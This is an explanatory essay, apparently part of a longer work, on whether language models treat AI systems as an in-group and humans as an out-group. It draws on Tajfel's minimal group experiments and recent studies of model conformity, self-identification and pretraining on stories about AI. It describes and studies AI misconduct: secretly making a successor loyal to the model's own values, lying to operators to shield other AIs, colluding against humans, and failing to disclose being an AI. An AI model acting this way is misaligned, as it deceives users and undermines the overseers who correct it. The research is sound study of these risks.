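# Social identity theory and AI systems that see themselves as one group

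## Social identity theory and the question it raises about AI systems

Social identity theory, from social psychology, is about how belonging to groups affects the way people see themselves and treat others. Henri Tajfel and John Turner gave the theory its classic statement in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979). They argued that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they see themselves as belonging to, and that because they want a good self-image, they want those groups to compare well with others. An *in-group* is a group a person sees themselves as belonging to, and an *out-group* is one they contrast with it. *In-group favoritism* means treating or rating in-group members better because of their membership. The theory grew out of the surprising finding that people show this favoritism even when experimenters sort them into groups by a trivial test or at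 random.

The theory bears on artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, commonly describe themselves as AI systems, and many now work alongside other AI systems while serving human users. They could therefore sort those they interact with into two groups, AI systems and humans. If a model treats AI systems as "we", does it come to favor them and distrust humans? Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask almost exactly this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. Earlier research on bias in AI mostly dealt with unequal treatment of different kinds of people, by gender or religion for example, whereas Wang and colleagues study a division between machines and people. They suggest that once a model draws this line, it may come to see pursuing its own goals in ways that harm humans as acceptable, which could lead to manipulation or deception.

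Here, words like "we" and "distrust" describe what a model writes and does, such as which recipient it gives more to, whose statements it gives less weight, and whom it helps even when that means giving something up. They do not imply that the model feels anything.

### The minimal group experiments

Up to the 1960s, psychologists tended to explain prejudice either by personality or by conflict of interest. On the second view, which Tajfel and Turner trace to Muzafer Sherif, groups become hostile when they compete for something scarce. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) wanted to see whether people would still discriminate when neither self-interest nor existing hostility could explain it. They created what psychologists now call a *minimal group*, whose members share only an arbitrary label and have no common history, contact or interest.

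Tajfel described the work to a general audience in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970. The first experiment took place in Bristol with 64 boys aged 14 and 15. Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments* reports that they came from the same school, year and house, so they already knew each other to some extent. In groups of eight, the boys estimated the number of dots in a display. The experimenters then privately told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", but they had assigned the labels at random.

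In the main part of the experiment, each boy worked alone through a booklet, dividing points between two other boys on every page. Each point was worth a tenth of a penny in real money. He was never one of the recipients, so he could not enrich himself directly. The booklet identified them only by a code number and a group label, so he could not reward a friend or punish an enemy.

When both recipients came from the same group, the boys mostly divided the points fairly. When only one recipient came from their own group, they tended to give him more. The teaching site Open Textbooks gives the example of a boy who awards 8 points to the in-group member and 3 to the other, although he could have given each of them 13.

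A second experiment used 48 boys of the same age and a different pretext. According to Age of the Sage's *Minimal Group Paradigm Studies*, the boys looked at six pairs of abstract paintings, each pair with one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and said which they preferred without knowing who had painted which. The experimenters then assigned them to a "Klee" or a "Kandinsky" group, again at random. On one type of page, each extra point for one boy meant a point less for the other, with options running from 18 and 5 to 5 and 18. The most even splits were 12/11 and 11/12. Brown (2011) reports in *Prejudice* that more than 70 percent of the boys made choices that favored their own group, and that the average choice lay between 14/9 and 13/10, which clearly favored the boy's own group but was well short of the maximum.

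In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel told participants that their groups were assigned at random, and the participants still favored their own group. This suggests that shared taste alone does not explain why boys in the Klee group favored each other. A random group label produced more discrimination than a real similarity between individuals who had no group label.

A more difficult objection is that the experimenters had, in effect, told the boys what to do, because mentioning groups implied that groups were supposed to matter. Tajfel and Turner had two replies. First, participants who talked about the experiment afterwards shared no common idea of the "right" way to behave. Only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and even they did not always act on it. Second, even if a hint was enough, it could as easily have suggested fairness, or a joint effort to get as much money as possible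 out of the experimenters, so the fact that it so reliably produced competition would still need explaining. The second reply seems fair, but it leaves more room for a cultural explanation than it appears to, since a culture that teaches people to compete whenever someone mentions teams would produce the same results.

Later work has at least shown that the finding is not limited to one English school. Brown counts more than twenty replications in several countries. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though much more in some than in others.

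### One allocation matrix, worked through

Each page of the booklets, or matrix, made the boys choose between several possible aims, so Tajfel and his colleagues could test which ones they were pursuing. *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) reproduces the most informative of these matrices. The allocator must choose one column. The last two rows below, which did not appear in the booklet, give the in-group member's lead and the total payout.

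| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Out-group member | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Lead | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 |

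Each step to the right gives the in-group member one more point and the out-group member two more, so the total rises by three and the in-group member's lead falls by one. Someone who wants the most points for the in-group member should therefore choose 19/25, and so should someone who wants the largest total for both. Someone who wants equality should choose 13/13. Only someone who wants the in-group member to be as far ahead as possible should choose 7/1, which gives that member a lead of 6 points but 12 fewer points than 19/25 would.

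Tajfel and colleagues found that this wish to be ahead was the clearest influence on the boys' choices. In Brown's account, the average choice on this matrix fell between 13/13 and 12/11, which is much milder than 7/1. Even so, the boys gave a member of their own group six or seven points fewer than he would have received at the right-hand end, which left their group level with the other or just ahead of it.

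When a participant ticks the middle of a single page, the choice could reflect either a preference for equality or a habit of ticking the middle, so the experimenters also presented the matrix with the groups swapped. On the swapped page, the in-group member gets the row from 1 to 25, and every aim except equality favors the same choice, 25 for the in-group and 19 for the out-group. Comparing the two pages gives a *pull score*. In Blank's example, a participant chooses 21 for the in-group and 17 for the out-group on the swapped page, which is 10 steps toward the largest payout. On the page above, the same participant chooses 10/7, only 3 steps toward the largest payout. The difference, 10 − 3 = 7 out of a possible 12, measures how strongly the wish for a lead pulled the participant away from the largest payout. The opposite pull, of money against the lead, is 10 − 9 = 1. Blank treats the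 remaining 4 points as the pull of fairness.

Blank mainly objects to relying on averages. In his own experiment with 32 participants, fairness was the strongest pull for about half. Seven mostly wanted the in-group ahead, two wanted the out-group ahead, and one favored the largest joint payout. Several seemed to be keeping everybody's payout low. The average pull toward an in-group lead was 0.67, which was not distinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. An average can shift because everyone favors one option slightly or because a minority favors it strongly, and those two patterns probably need different explanations. The same caution applies to language models, where a reported "bias" may be an average over many very different runs.

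### From categories to competition

Hornsey (2008), in *Social identity theory*, notes how odd it is that a theory that puts great weight on social context grew out of experiments stripped of nearly all context. Tajfel and Turner concluded that, since so little was needed to start a competition, something in the relation between groups must be at work besides conflict over resources. Their account of it has three steps.

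Social identity theory begins with *categorization*. People sort the social world into kinds, such as teachers, Catholics or Welsh speakers, to make it easier to deal with. Brown interprets the minimal group experiments in a similar way. On this reading, the boys had only meaningless code numbers and almost meaningless group labels to go on, so they used the labels to make sense of a strange task.

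People also sort themselves into social categories. Doing this in a given context is *self-categorization*, and when the category becomes part of how people see themselves, Tajfel and Turner call this *identification*. They define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the categories he or she belongs to. They define a group as people who see themselves as members of the same category, have some emotional involvement in that membership, and broadly agree on how good or bad it is to belong.

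People then judge their group's value by *comparison* with particular other groups on qualities they care about, and a favorable comparison brings prestige. Since people want to think well of themselves, they want the in-group to differ favorably from the out-group, which psychologists call *positive distinctiveness*. When the comparison is unfavorable, people may try to join a better group or improve the standing of their own. The boys in the Bristol experiments could compare their groups only on money, which would explain why some gave up points to put their own group ahead.

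A wish for self-esteem may not be what drives all this. Psychologists have proposed other motives, including an expectation of favors in return and obedience to group norms. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), researchers have largely abandoned the claim that a favorable comparison raises a person's self-esteem, for lack of evidence.

Tajfel and Turner expected the process to occur only under three conditions. First, people must have made the membership part of their self-image. Being defined as a group by others is not enough, although people can come to accept a definition that others keep repeating over time. Second, the situation must allow a comparison on something that matters to the people in it. Third, the out-group must be worth comparing with, which often means that it is similar or close by.

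Turner tested some of this with 144 male undergraduates. He had pairs of three-person teams discuss the same issue, supposedly as a measure of verbal intelligence, and then rate each other's work. Arts students believed verbal intelligence was important for them and science students did not, and the arts students favored their own team's work more. On some measures, teams were also more biased against a team from their own faculty than against one from the other faculty. Tajfel and Turner admit that the results were messy in other respects, but they fit the idea that people compete when a comparison involves something they value.

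Even committed members of a group do not act as members all the time. Tajfel and Turner describe a scale with spouses or old friends, who deal with each other as individuals, near one end. Soldiers from opposing armies in a battle, who treat each other almost entirely as members of a side, are near the other. People move closer to the soldiers' end as conflict between their groups intensifies. Later researchers call the degree to which a category guides behavior at a given moment its *salience*. For a French-speaking academic in Canada, being a francophone may be salient in one meeting and being a chemist in the next.

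### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers first adjust the network's numerical settings until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. This stage is called *pretraining*. The text includes many accounts of group behavior, from football rivalries to civil wars, as well as decades of science fiction about machines turning on their makers and textbook descriptions of the minimal group experiments. Wang and colleagues think any group bias in models reflects such patterns, learned from records of human social life. That is plausible, but it makes the old objection about hints harder to dismiss, because a model that favors "its" group on a Tajfel matrix may just be continuing the text as similar accounts in its training data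 do.

A freshly pretrained model, or base model, continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add *instruction tuning*, which is further training on requests and good replies, and usually more training that rewards answers people or other models rate highly. The result is an assistant with a name and a fairly steady manner that typically says it is an AI when asked. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) left base models out of his experiments because they could not reliably produce answers in the required format. He also points out that a model may carry biased associations and still behave evenly, since training can restrain its behavior without erasing the associations. A model's behavior therefore can't be inferred directly from the text it learned from.

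The company that deploys a model normally adds a *system prompt*, a block of text that comes before the conversation and gives the model instructions and often a role to play. Experimenters create groups by writing a group label into this prompt or the messages that follow it, much as Tajfel told a boy that he was an overestimator.

An *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps, often with tools, memory or other agents. Wang and colleagues describe its usual parts as a profile that sets its role, a memory of what has happened, and a routine in which it writes and stores reflections on each step. In Lee's simulations, each of 20 agents had a short personality description, a group label, scores for how far it trusted each of the others, and a running summary of events that the software refreshed every 20 turns. During such a run, the software changes the text it feeds to the network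 but not the network itself. That text contains the agent's group membership and its history with other agents, so an experimenter can add, hide or delete this information at will, which a psychologist cannot do with human participants.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers search this text for signs that group membership influenced the answer, such as a remark about a fellow AI. The text is useful but imperfect evidence, because it can leave out reasons that affected the answer.

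### The argument in six premises

The worry that Wang and colleagues raise is really a chain of claims, and it is easier to test one link at a time:

1. A language model categorizes itself as an AI system, at least in some contexts.
2. This self-categorization produces favoritism toward other AI systems.
3. The favoritism brings with it distrust of humans.
4. Membership also supports costly loyalty: the model accepts a cost to itself or its task for the sake of other AI systems.
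5. Competition with humans, or low status beside them, turns the division into conflict.
6. Findings about people hold for language models.

Any of these could be false while the rest are true. On the first, a model's answer "I am an AI" states a fact about the model, and may only repeat what its developers trained it to answer. Tajfel and Turner's condition that others' definitions are not enough is especially relevant here, since other people wrote nearly everything that defines a model as an AI. AI is also not the only category a model could belong to. A coding agent may equally be a member of a project team whose other members are human.

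Categories that cut across each other can sharply weaken bias, at least in the laboratory. Brown recounts an experiment by Jean-Claude Deschamps and Willem Doise in which boys and girls played games around a table. When the boys and girls sat in separate groups, each sex thought it had done better. When the experimenter handed out red and blue pens so that each color group contained both boys and girls, the difference disappeared. Outside the laboratory, one category often matters more than the others anyway. Children in Hong Kong who rated imaginary classmates cared more about gender than ethnicity, and in Bangladesh religion mattered more than nationality or language. It is an open question which category would matter most for an AI agent on a mixed team.

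The second premise may be false even for a model that does categorize itself as an AI system, because identifying with a group need not mean favoring it. About half of Blank's participants were mainly fair. OECS adds that strong identification with a group does not lead directly to favoritism, which tends to decrease in cooperative settings and increase in competitive ones. Agents might also favor their own group over other agents without favoring it over humans. Wang and colleagues found that agents favored their own group when all the recipients were agents, but that this preference disappeared when they learned that the other group consisted of humans.

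*Out-group distrust* goes further than favoritism. It means discounting what out-group members say, or expecting harm from them, because of their membership. The boys in Bristol never had to decide whether to believe anyone. Tajfel and Turner do report one result that goes a little beyond liking one's own side, though it shows stinginess rather than distrust. When participants divided money between two members of the out-group, they gave away less in total than when they divided it between two members of the in-group, even though giving more would have cost the in-group nothing. Distrust may also depend less on favoritism than premise 3 implies. A model that has encountered thousands of users who try to trick it might discount what humans say without preferring other AI systems.

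*Loyalty*, in the sense of premise 4, requires giving something up. Allocators in the original experiments gave up nothing, because they never divided money between themselves and someone else. Turner later had people do this, and found that they kept relatively less for themselves when sharing with an anonymous member of their own minimal group than when sharing with an outsider. This sacrifice was real but small. Abandoning an assigned task or lying to an operator to protect another AI agent would be a far more serious act, and no result from allocation matrices could establish that an AI agent would do it.

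Low status does not reliably produce conflict, even in people. Tajfel and Turner cite many cases in which members of a subordinate group thought well of the dominant group and poorly of their own, as long as they accepted the ranking as legitimate. A model that accepts human authority as legitimate might be in a similar position. Premise 5 therefore needs an account of what would make the ranking look illegitimate. It also needs evidence of *out-group hostility*, meaning that members disparage or harm the out-group rather than just prefer their own group.

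Unlike the other premises, the sixth justifies using fifty years of experiments on people as evidence about machines. How plausible it is depends on why people favor their groups. If sorting the world into categories is enough to cause favoritism, as Brown's reading suggests, then a system that sorts might well show the same bias. If favoritism serves a need to feel good about oneself, a system without that need should not show it, except by imitation. Experiments on models can partly avoid this problem, because a direct finding that agents favor agents doesn't depend on experiments on people. But such experiments cover a limited number of models and situations, and predictions beyond them have to rely on the human evidence.

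The number of premises also matters. If someone thought each premise 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be about 26 percent. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. The first two are enough to predict that an AI system will be too lenient when asked to check another AI system's work, and a direct experiment could do without the sixth.

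## When a language model counts itself among AI systems

Tajfel and Turner thought that a group membership affects how people treat others only once they have made it part of their self-image. They said much less about when this happens, or why someone acts as a parent in the morning and as a union member in the afternoon. Turner took up that question in the 1980s, and in 1987 he and four colleagues set out their answer, *self-categorization theory*, in the book *Rediscovering the Social Group*. Premise 1 is that a language model categorizes itself as an AI system in at least some contexts, and their theory offers a way to work out which contexts those might be.

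### How a category becomes salient

People can categorize themselves at several levels. At the personal level, a nurse thinks of herself as an individual with her own habits and opinions. At the group level, she thinks of herself as a nurse, usually in contrast with doctors or hospital managers, for example. At the human level, she thinks of herself as a human being, in contrast with animals or machines. Turner and colleagues meant these levels only as examples. In their view, people have no fixed stock of identities and can form a new category on the spot. A person's sense of who they are stays stable only as long as the person and their surroundings stay stable.

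A language model is an odd case at the human level because it learned most of its language from people, who often write "we" to mean human beings and not machines. The model could keep using "we" as people do, treat humans as a group it does not belong to, or put humans and AI systems together in a wider category, such as everyone working on a project.

One of the two things that decide whether a category becomes salient is *accessibility*, meaning how readily a person uses the category, given past experience, current goals and how much the membership matters to them. Someone who often thinks of herself as an American will easily do so again in a new setting. For a model, the nearest equivalents are probably how often a category came up in training and whether the prompt mentions it.

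The other is *fit*, or how well the category matches what the person observes. *Comparative fit* is high when members of each category resemble each other and differ from members of the other. *Normative fit* is high when they also differ in the way the observer expects. Suppose the AI systems on a committee all vote one way and the humans all vote the other. If the vote is about handing more work to AI systems, the split matches a common expectation about machines and people, so both kinds of fit are high. If the vote is about the font of the annual report, comparative fit is just as high but normative fit is low, and an observer might look for another explanation, such as a style guide that only the AI systems received.

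### The meta-contrast ratio

Turner and colleagues expressed comparative fit as the *meta-contrast ratio*, which is the mean difference between members of different categories divided by the mean difference between members of the same category. A higher ratio means the categories fit better.

Suppose two AI systems and two humans give their opinions on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI systems are at 2 and 3, and the humans are at 8 and 9. The four differences between an AI system and a human are 6, 7, 5 and 6, with a mean of 6. The two AI systems differ by 1, as do the two humans, so the mean difference within categories is 1. The ratio of the first mean to the second is 6, so "AI versus human" describes the disagreement very well.

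If the AI systems are now at 2 and 8 and the humans at 3 and 9, the differences between an AI system and a human are 1, 7, 5 and 1, with a mean of 3.5, while the two members of each category differ by 6. The ratio falls to 3.5/6, or about 0.58. The four opinions are the same as before, but "AI versus human" no longer explains who disagrees with whom. A better division pairs the AI system at 2 with the human at 3, and the AI system at 8 with the human at 9.

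The ratio also depends on who else is present. In the last three rows below, a project team has AI systems at 1 and 2 and humans at 3 and 4. Two human outsiders then join the discussion at 9 and 10.

| Opinions | Division | Mean difference between | Mean difference within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs 2, 3; humans 8, 9 | AI / human | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| AIs 2, 8; humans 3, 9 | AI / human | 3.5 | 6 | 0.58 |
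| AIs 2, 8; humans 3, 9 | low / high opinion | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Team only: AIs 1, 2; humans 3, 4 | AI / human | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Team plus human outsiders 9, 10 | AI / human | 5 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Team plus human outsiders 9, 10 | team / outsiders | 7 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Nobody on the team has changed their mind, but once the outsiders arrive, "our team" fits much better than "AI versus human". An AI agent on a mixed team should therefore be least likely to treat its human colleagues as an out-group when opinions don't divide along human and AI lines, or when the whole team faces someone it disagrees with more. Having several copies of one model on the team would make the agent more likely to see humans as an out-group, since copies tend to give similar answers, which reduces the differences among the AI systems.

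All this assumes that models respond to fit as people do, which is an open question. Researchers could test it by changing the opinions while keeping the labels "AI" and "human" fixed. If a model's behavior followed the label regardless of the opinions, its self-categorization would work differently from people's.

### Acting as a typical member

When a category becomes salient, people come to see themselves less as unique individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the category. Turner and colleagues call this *depersonalization*, by which they mean a change in how people define themselves rather than a loss of self. It is unrelated to the clinical symptom of the same name. People then engage in *self-stereotyping*, applying to themselves what they believe is typical of the group and acting on its norms. A new police officer who is shy among friends may speak confidently in uniform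 because she thinks police officers speak that way.

The traits that seem typical of a group also depend on what it is compared with. Psychologists may think of themselves as rigorous scientists around artists, but less so around physicists. An AI system might likewise seem tireless and unemotional next to a human, but chatty and flexible next to a calculator.

The effect of self-categorization on behavior therefore depends on what the person or model has learned that members of the category are like. A model that identifies strongly with AI systems could become more hostile to humans if it has learned that AI systems are hostile, or more helpful if it has learned that they are helpful.

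### Three states that are easy to confuse

A model can answer correctly when asked whether it is an AI, and this need not affect anything else it does. Similarly, most left-handed people know that they are left-handed but rarely act on behalf of left-handed people as a group.

A model can also *identify with AI systems as a class*, meaning that its membership in the class affects its behavior. It might refer to AI systems as "we", follow what it takes to be their norms, or give their opinions more weight because they come from AI systems. Premises 2 to 5 require at least this level of identification.

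Finally, a model could *see all AI systems as one entity*, with a common purpose and a common fate. In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the word *entitativity* for how much a collection of people looks like a single thing. The cues he described include similarity, closeness and common fate. Strangers on a train have little entitativity until the train breaks down and they are stuck together. AI systems as a whole give mixed cues. Many have similar designs and have learned from similar text, but competing companies build them, and they do different jobs for different people. A set of agents working on one task is more likely to look like a single entity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) mentions an incident in which agents referred to themselves as "the collective".

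William Swann and colleagues introduced a related idea, *identity fusion*, which is a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. The personal self stays strong, rather than receding behind the group identity as it does in depersonalization, but its boundary with the group becomes porous. Fused people tend to regard other group members as family. The concept is hard to apply to a language model because it is defined as a feeling. A model might show a behavioral version of it by treating a threat to any AI system as a threat to itself.

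People often mistake evidence of one of these states for evidence of another. For example, a preference for AI systems' opinions would show that a model identifies with AI systems, but not that it considers them all to be one thing.

### Where "I am an AI" comes from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models learn to speak as AI systems. Šekrst studied two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published versions saved at many points during training. She could therefore see when the models began to speak this way, and she could also count phrases in their training text.

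Pythia was pretrained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations by one Pythia model contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. When asked whether it was conscious, the model continued the text as some human speaker would, for example a person discussing meditation.

OLMo 2's pretraining text does include chatbot transcripts. The base model mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29 percent of its continuations, but it rarely spoke as one, and 74 percent of the cases where it did came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. According to Šekrst, the model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves without treating itself as one of them.

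The model spoke as an AI in 1.8 percent of its continuations just before instruction tuning and in 31.1 percent just after. The increase came from the example conversations used for tuning, where the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.28 times per billion in one large OLMo-style pretraining collection. The model's developers chose those conversations, so its habit of calling itself an AI goes back to their decision.

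The habit also depended on formatting. Chat models normally receive text with hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst left the markers out, the tuned models spoke as AI systems in only 5 to 7 percent of continuations. Even with the markers in place, the finished OLMo 2 model described a human life in 24 of 25 cases when she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. The model was able to describe an AI's day, and did so in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI.

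The fact that the words come from training is only weak evidence against premise 1, since people also learn most of their identities from others, as a child learns that she is Welsh. The variation in the model's self-description is not enough either, because self-categorization theory expects people's self-descriptions to vary too. On that theory, the hidden markers could be a cue that makes the category "AI assistant" accessible. The diaries are stronger evidence against the premise. A person who stops thinking of herself as a nurse for an evening still knows what her day was like, but this model, when told to write as itself, described someone else's day. In a model like that, "AI system" seems to be part of a manner of speaking that certain prompts bring out.

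The largest models in Šekrst's study have about 1.4 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Leading assistants have far more, and they also receive much more training in a particular character. Šekrst leaves open whether such an assistant would write its diary as an AI.

### Who counts as "we"

Larger models can also write as if they were human, in a different way. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 recent models, without a system prompt, on messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. It checked for several kinds of behavior that make a chatbot seem human, including the use of words like "we" or "ours" in a way that implies the model belongs to humanity.

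When the user was talking about parenting, models did this in 92 percent of the checks. Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had already drawn an unwanted reply from at least one model, and checked each message only for the faults it seemed likely to provoke. So 92 percent is the rate on messages chosen to bring the behavior out, and parenting accounted for less than 7 percent of those messages. Across all topics, the best and worst models differed by 39 percentage points on this kind of "we," which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over it.

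In a related and more widespread failure, models did not say that they were AI systems when users showed signs of treating them as real people. The 26 models failed this check 63 percent of the time on average, and Grok 4.7, which had the fewest faults overall, failed it 53 percent of the time. With extra reasoning before the answer, Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate on this check rose slightly, from 21 to 25 percent.

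These models would surely have answered correctly if asked whether they were AI systems, but in a warm conversation about someone's children the category was apparently not salient enough to affect what they wrote. Advice on parenting is full of sentences like "we all lose our patience sometimes", and a model that has read a lot of it will write the same way, so this wording doesn't show that the models identify with humans. A "we" that includes AI systems calls for the same caution, since science fiction is full of AI characters who talk that way.

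The category that matters to a model may also be narrower than "AI". In a word-association experiment, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. A GPT model favored GPT only after the prompt identified it as GPT. If product names work like this, a model might place itself with its own product line and treat rival AI systems as outsiders, rather than group all AI systems together in opposition to humans.

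Some developers try to influence directly whether a model identifies with other AI systems. Anthropic trains its model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. The document states that Claude is an AI and not a human, but that it need not understand itself through earlier ideas about AI, including those from science fiction. Anthropic writes that many AI models share deep structural similarities with Claude, yet Claude "need not see its values and character as similar" to theirs. The company describes Claude as having emerged mainly from human experience, and hopes that AI and humanity will flourish together. It also asks Claude to refuse to help other AI systems, or other copies of itself, with unsafe actions.

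Anthropic wants Claude to know that it is an AI without identifying with AI systems as a class. This aim is coherent, and the example of left-handed people suggests it is possible. But the constitution only states what Anthropic intends, so how far the training succeeds has to be judged from Claude's behavior.

### What one sentence in a prompt can do

Even if the category "AI system" mostly has little influence on a language model's behavior, the experiment by Soffer and colleagues suggests that one or two sentences are enough to give it some effect. They gave 12 openly available models questions with a single correct answer. Each model also saw the answers of seven other participants, who all agreed on the same wrong one. They measured *conformity*, or how often the model switched from the answer it had reached alone to the wrong one.

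With no mention of groups, the models conformed 13.3 percent of the time. In another version, the system prompt described the model as an AI assistant and added, "Some participants are AI assistants like you; others are human participants." When the seven other participants were labeled "AI assistant", conformity rose to 17.4 percent.

Self-categorization theory predicts an effect in this direction. People look to others in their own category to find out what is true, because they expect similar people to see things similarly. The effect is much larger in humans. Soffer and colleagues based their design on a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent when the wrong answers came from the participants' own group.

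Expected accuracy can explain at most part of this conformity. Many of the questions were multiple-choice science items, and a model might reasonably guess that AI assistants do better on these than human volunteers. But Soffer and colleagues also told models that they belonged to "Group Blue", and seven wrong answers from Group Blue raised conformity to 16.4 percent, even though the group's name gives no reason to expect its members to know more science.

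A meaningless color label raised conformity almost as much as the label "AI assistant" did. If models already identified strongly with AI systems, one would expect a wider gap. It seems more likely that models respond to whatever grouping the prompt gives them, and that "AI" is one grouping among many. When the models reasoned before answering, the average rise in conformity to in-group majorities shrank to 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

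The prompt in this experiment named the category, placed the model in it and called the other AI assistants "like you". The results therefore apply to cases where someone has already distinguished AI systems from humans, and they can't show how often a model makes that distinction unprompted. This limitation may matter less in practice, since people who set up teams of agents often label each message as coming from an AI or a human, and many system prompts begin by telling the model that it is an AI assistant.

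### What models have learned that AI systems are like

Giving a model an identity may change its answers very little if that identity implies no particular views on the topic. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o moved toward Republican positions when a prompt told it that it was a Republican, but kept its usual political leanings when told it was a "Human", a label that doesn't imply a clear set of political opinions. The effect of the label "AI" may likewise depend on which views, if any, it implies.

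Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI changes how models behave when they are told that they are AI systems. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that had learned from about 550 billion tokens. The models differed in what they had read about AI:

- The *unfiltered* model read ordinary web text, including whatever it happened to contain about AI.
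- For the *filtered* model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. Their filter caught about 9 percent of the documents.
- The *misalignment* model read the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems behave badly. These made up about 1 percent of the total.
- The *alignment* model read the ordinary text plus a similar amount in which AI systems face the same kinds of situations and behave well.

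The artificial documents took many forms, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can either make it follow the goals the developers have specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The second choice is *misaligned*, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend.

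Some scenarios came from articles about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers deliberately wrote no documents about those. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any instruction tuning.

| What the model had read about AI | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (unfiltered) | 45% | 40% |
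| Very little (filtered) | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, so ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model behave worse when it plays an AI. Stories of well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to scenarios that no document had covered. Stories of badly behaved AI added only 6 points on the article scenarios and nothing on the others. Perhaps ordinary text already contains so many such stories that a few more hardly matter, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

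Instruction tuning and further training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. Afterwards, with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the alignment model. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the unfiltered one after the same further training, which doesn't fit a simple account in which models become what they are trained on. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct.

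This closely resembles self-stereotyping. The model learns what AI systems are like, a prompt identifies it as one, and it acts accordingly. Before instruction tuning, though, one could equally say that the model is predicting what a character called "AI assistant" would do, just as it would for a pirate or a judge. Šekrst's findings suggest that the model learns how AI systems behave during pretraining, and that instruction tuning then makes it speak as one of them. If so, the prediction about a character becomes the model's own conduct, whether or not it counts as self-stereotyping.

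The models may instead have learned something more general from the stories, such as that any character is more likely to make good choices than bad ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same scenarios but telling them that they are human employees. If the stories about AI changed the answers only when the models were told they were AI assistants, the case for self-stereotyping would be much stronger. The models were also small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

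For social identity theory, the most important gap in the stories is how AI systems treat each other. The stories mostly describe how an AI system behaves toward its developers and users, and few other texts cover this, apart from fiction in which AI systems band together against humans. An experiment could add stories in which AI systems side with one another or report each other's misconduct, to test whether models also learn a norm of group loyalty from what they read.

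The effect of identifying as an AI depends on both how strongly a model identifies and what it has learned is typical of AI systems. As a rough illustration, suppose a model makes the misaligned choice 20 percent of the time when it is not thinking of itself as an AI, and that identifying as one moves this rate halfway toward the rate it has learned is typical. Its rate would rise to 32.5 percent if the learned rate is 45 percent, and fall to 14.5 percent if the learned rate is 9 percent. The 20 percent starting rate and the linear shift are assumptions, but the directions of change would be the same for any starting rate between the two learned rates, even if the shift were not linear.

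Developers therefore have two remedies, which partly work against each other. Anthropic loosens the tie between its model and AI systems in general, which protects the model from a bad stereotype. Tice and colleagues improve the stereotype, which helps only to the extent that the model still applies it to itself. If a developer did both thoroughly, the improved stereotype would have little influence on the model.

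## Favoritism from a group label

Premise 2 is that a model that counts itself among AI systems will favor other AI systems. In the version closest to Tajfel's experiments, a group label is enough to cause this, even if the members have never dealt with each other. Favoritism that a visible label produces on its own is a *label effect*. Researchers have looked for something like it with pronouns, team names, personal descriptions and samples of machine-written text. Some of these tests involve no label, and one doesn't clearly involve a group, so interpreting each result requires knowing what the test varied.

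### "We are" and "They are"

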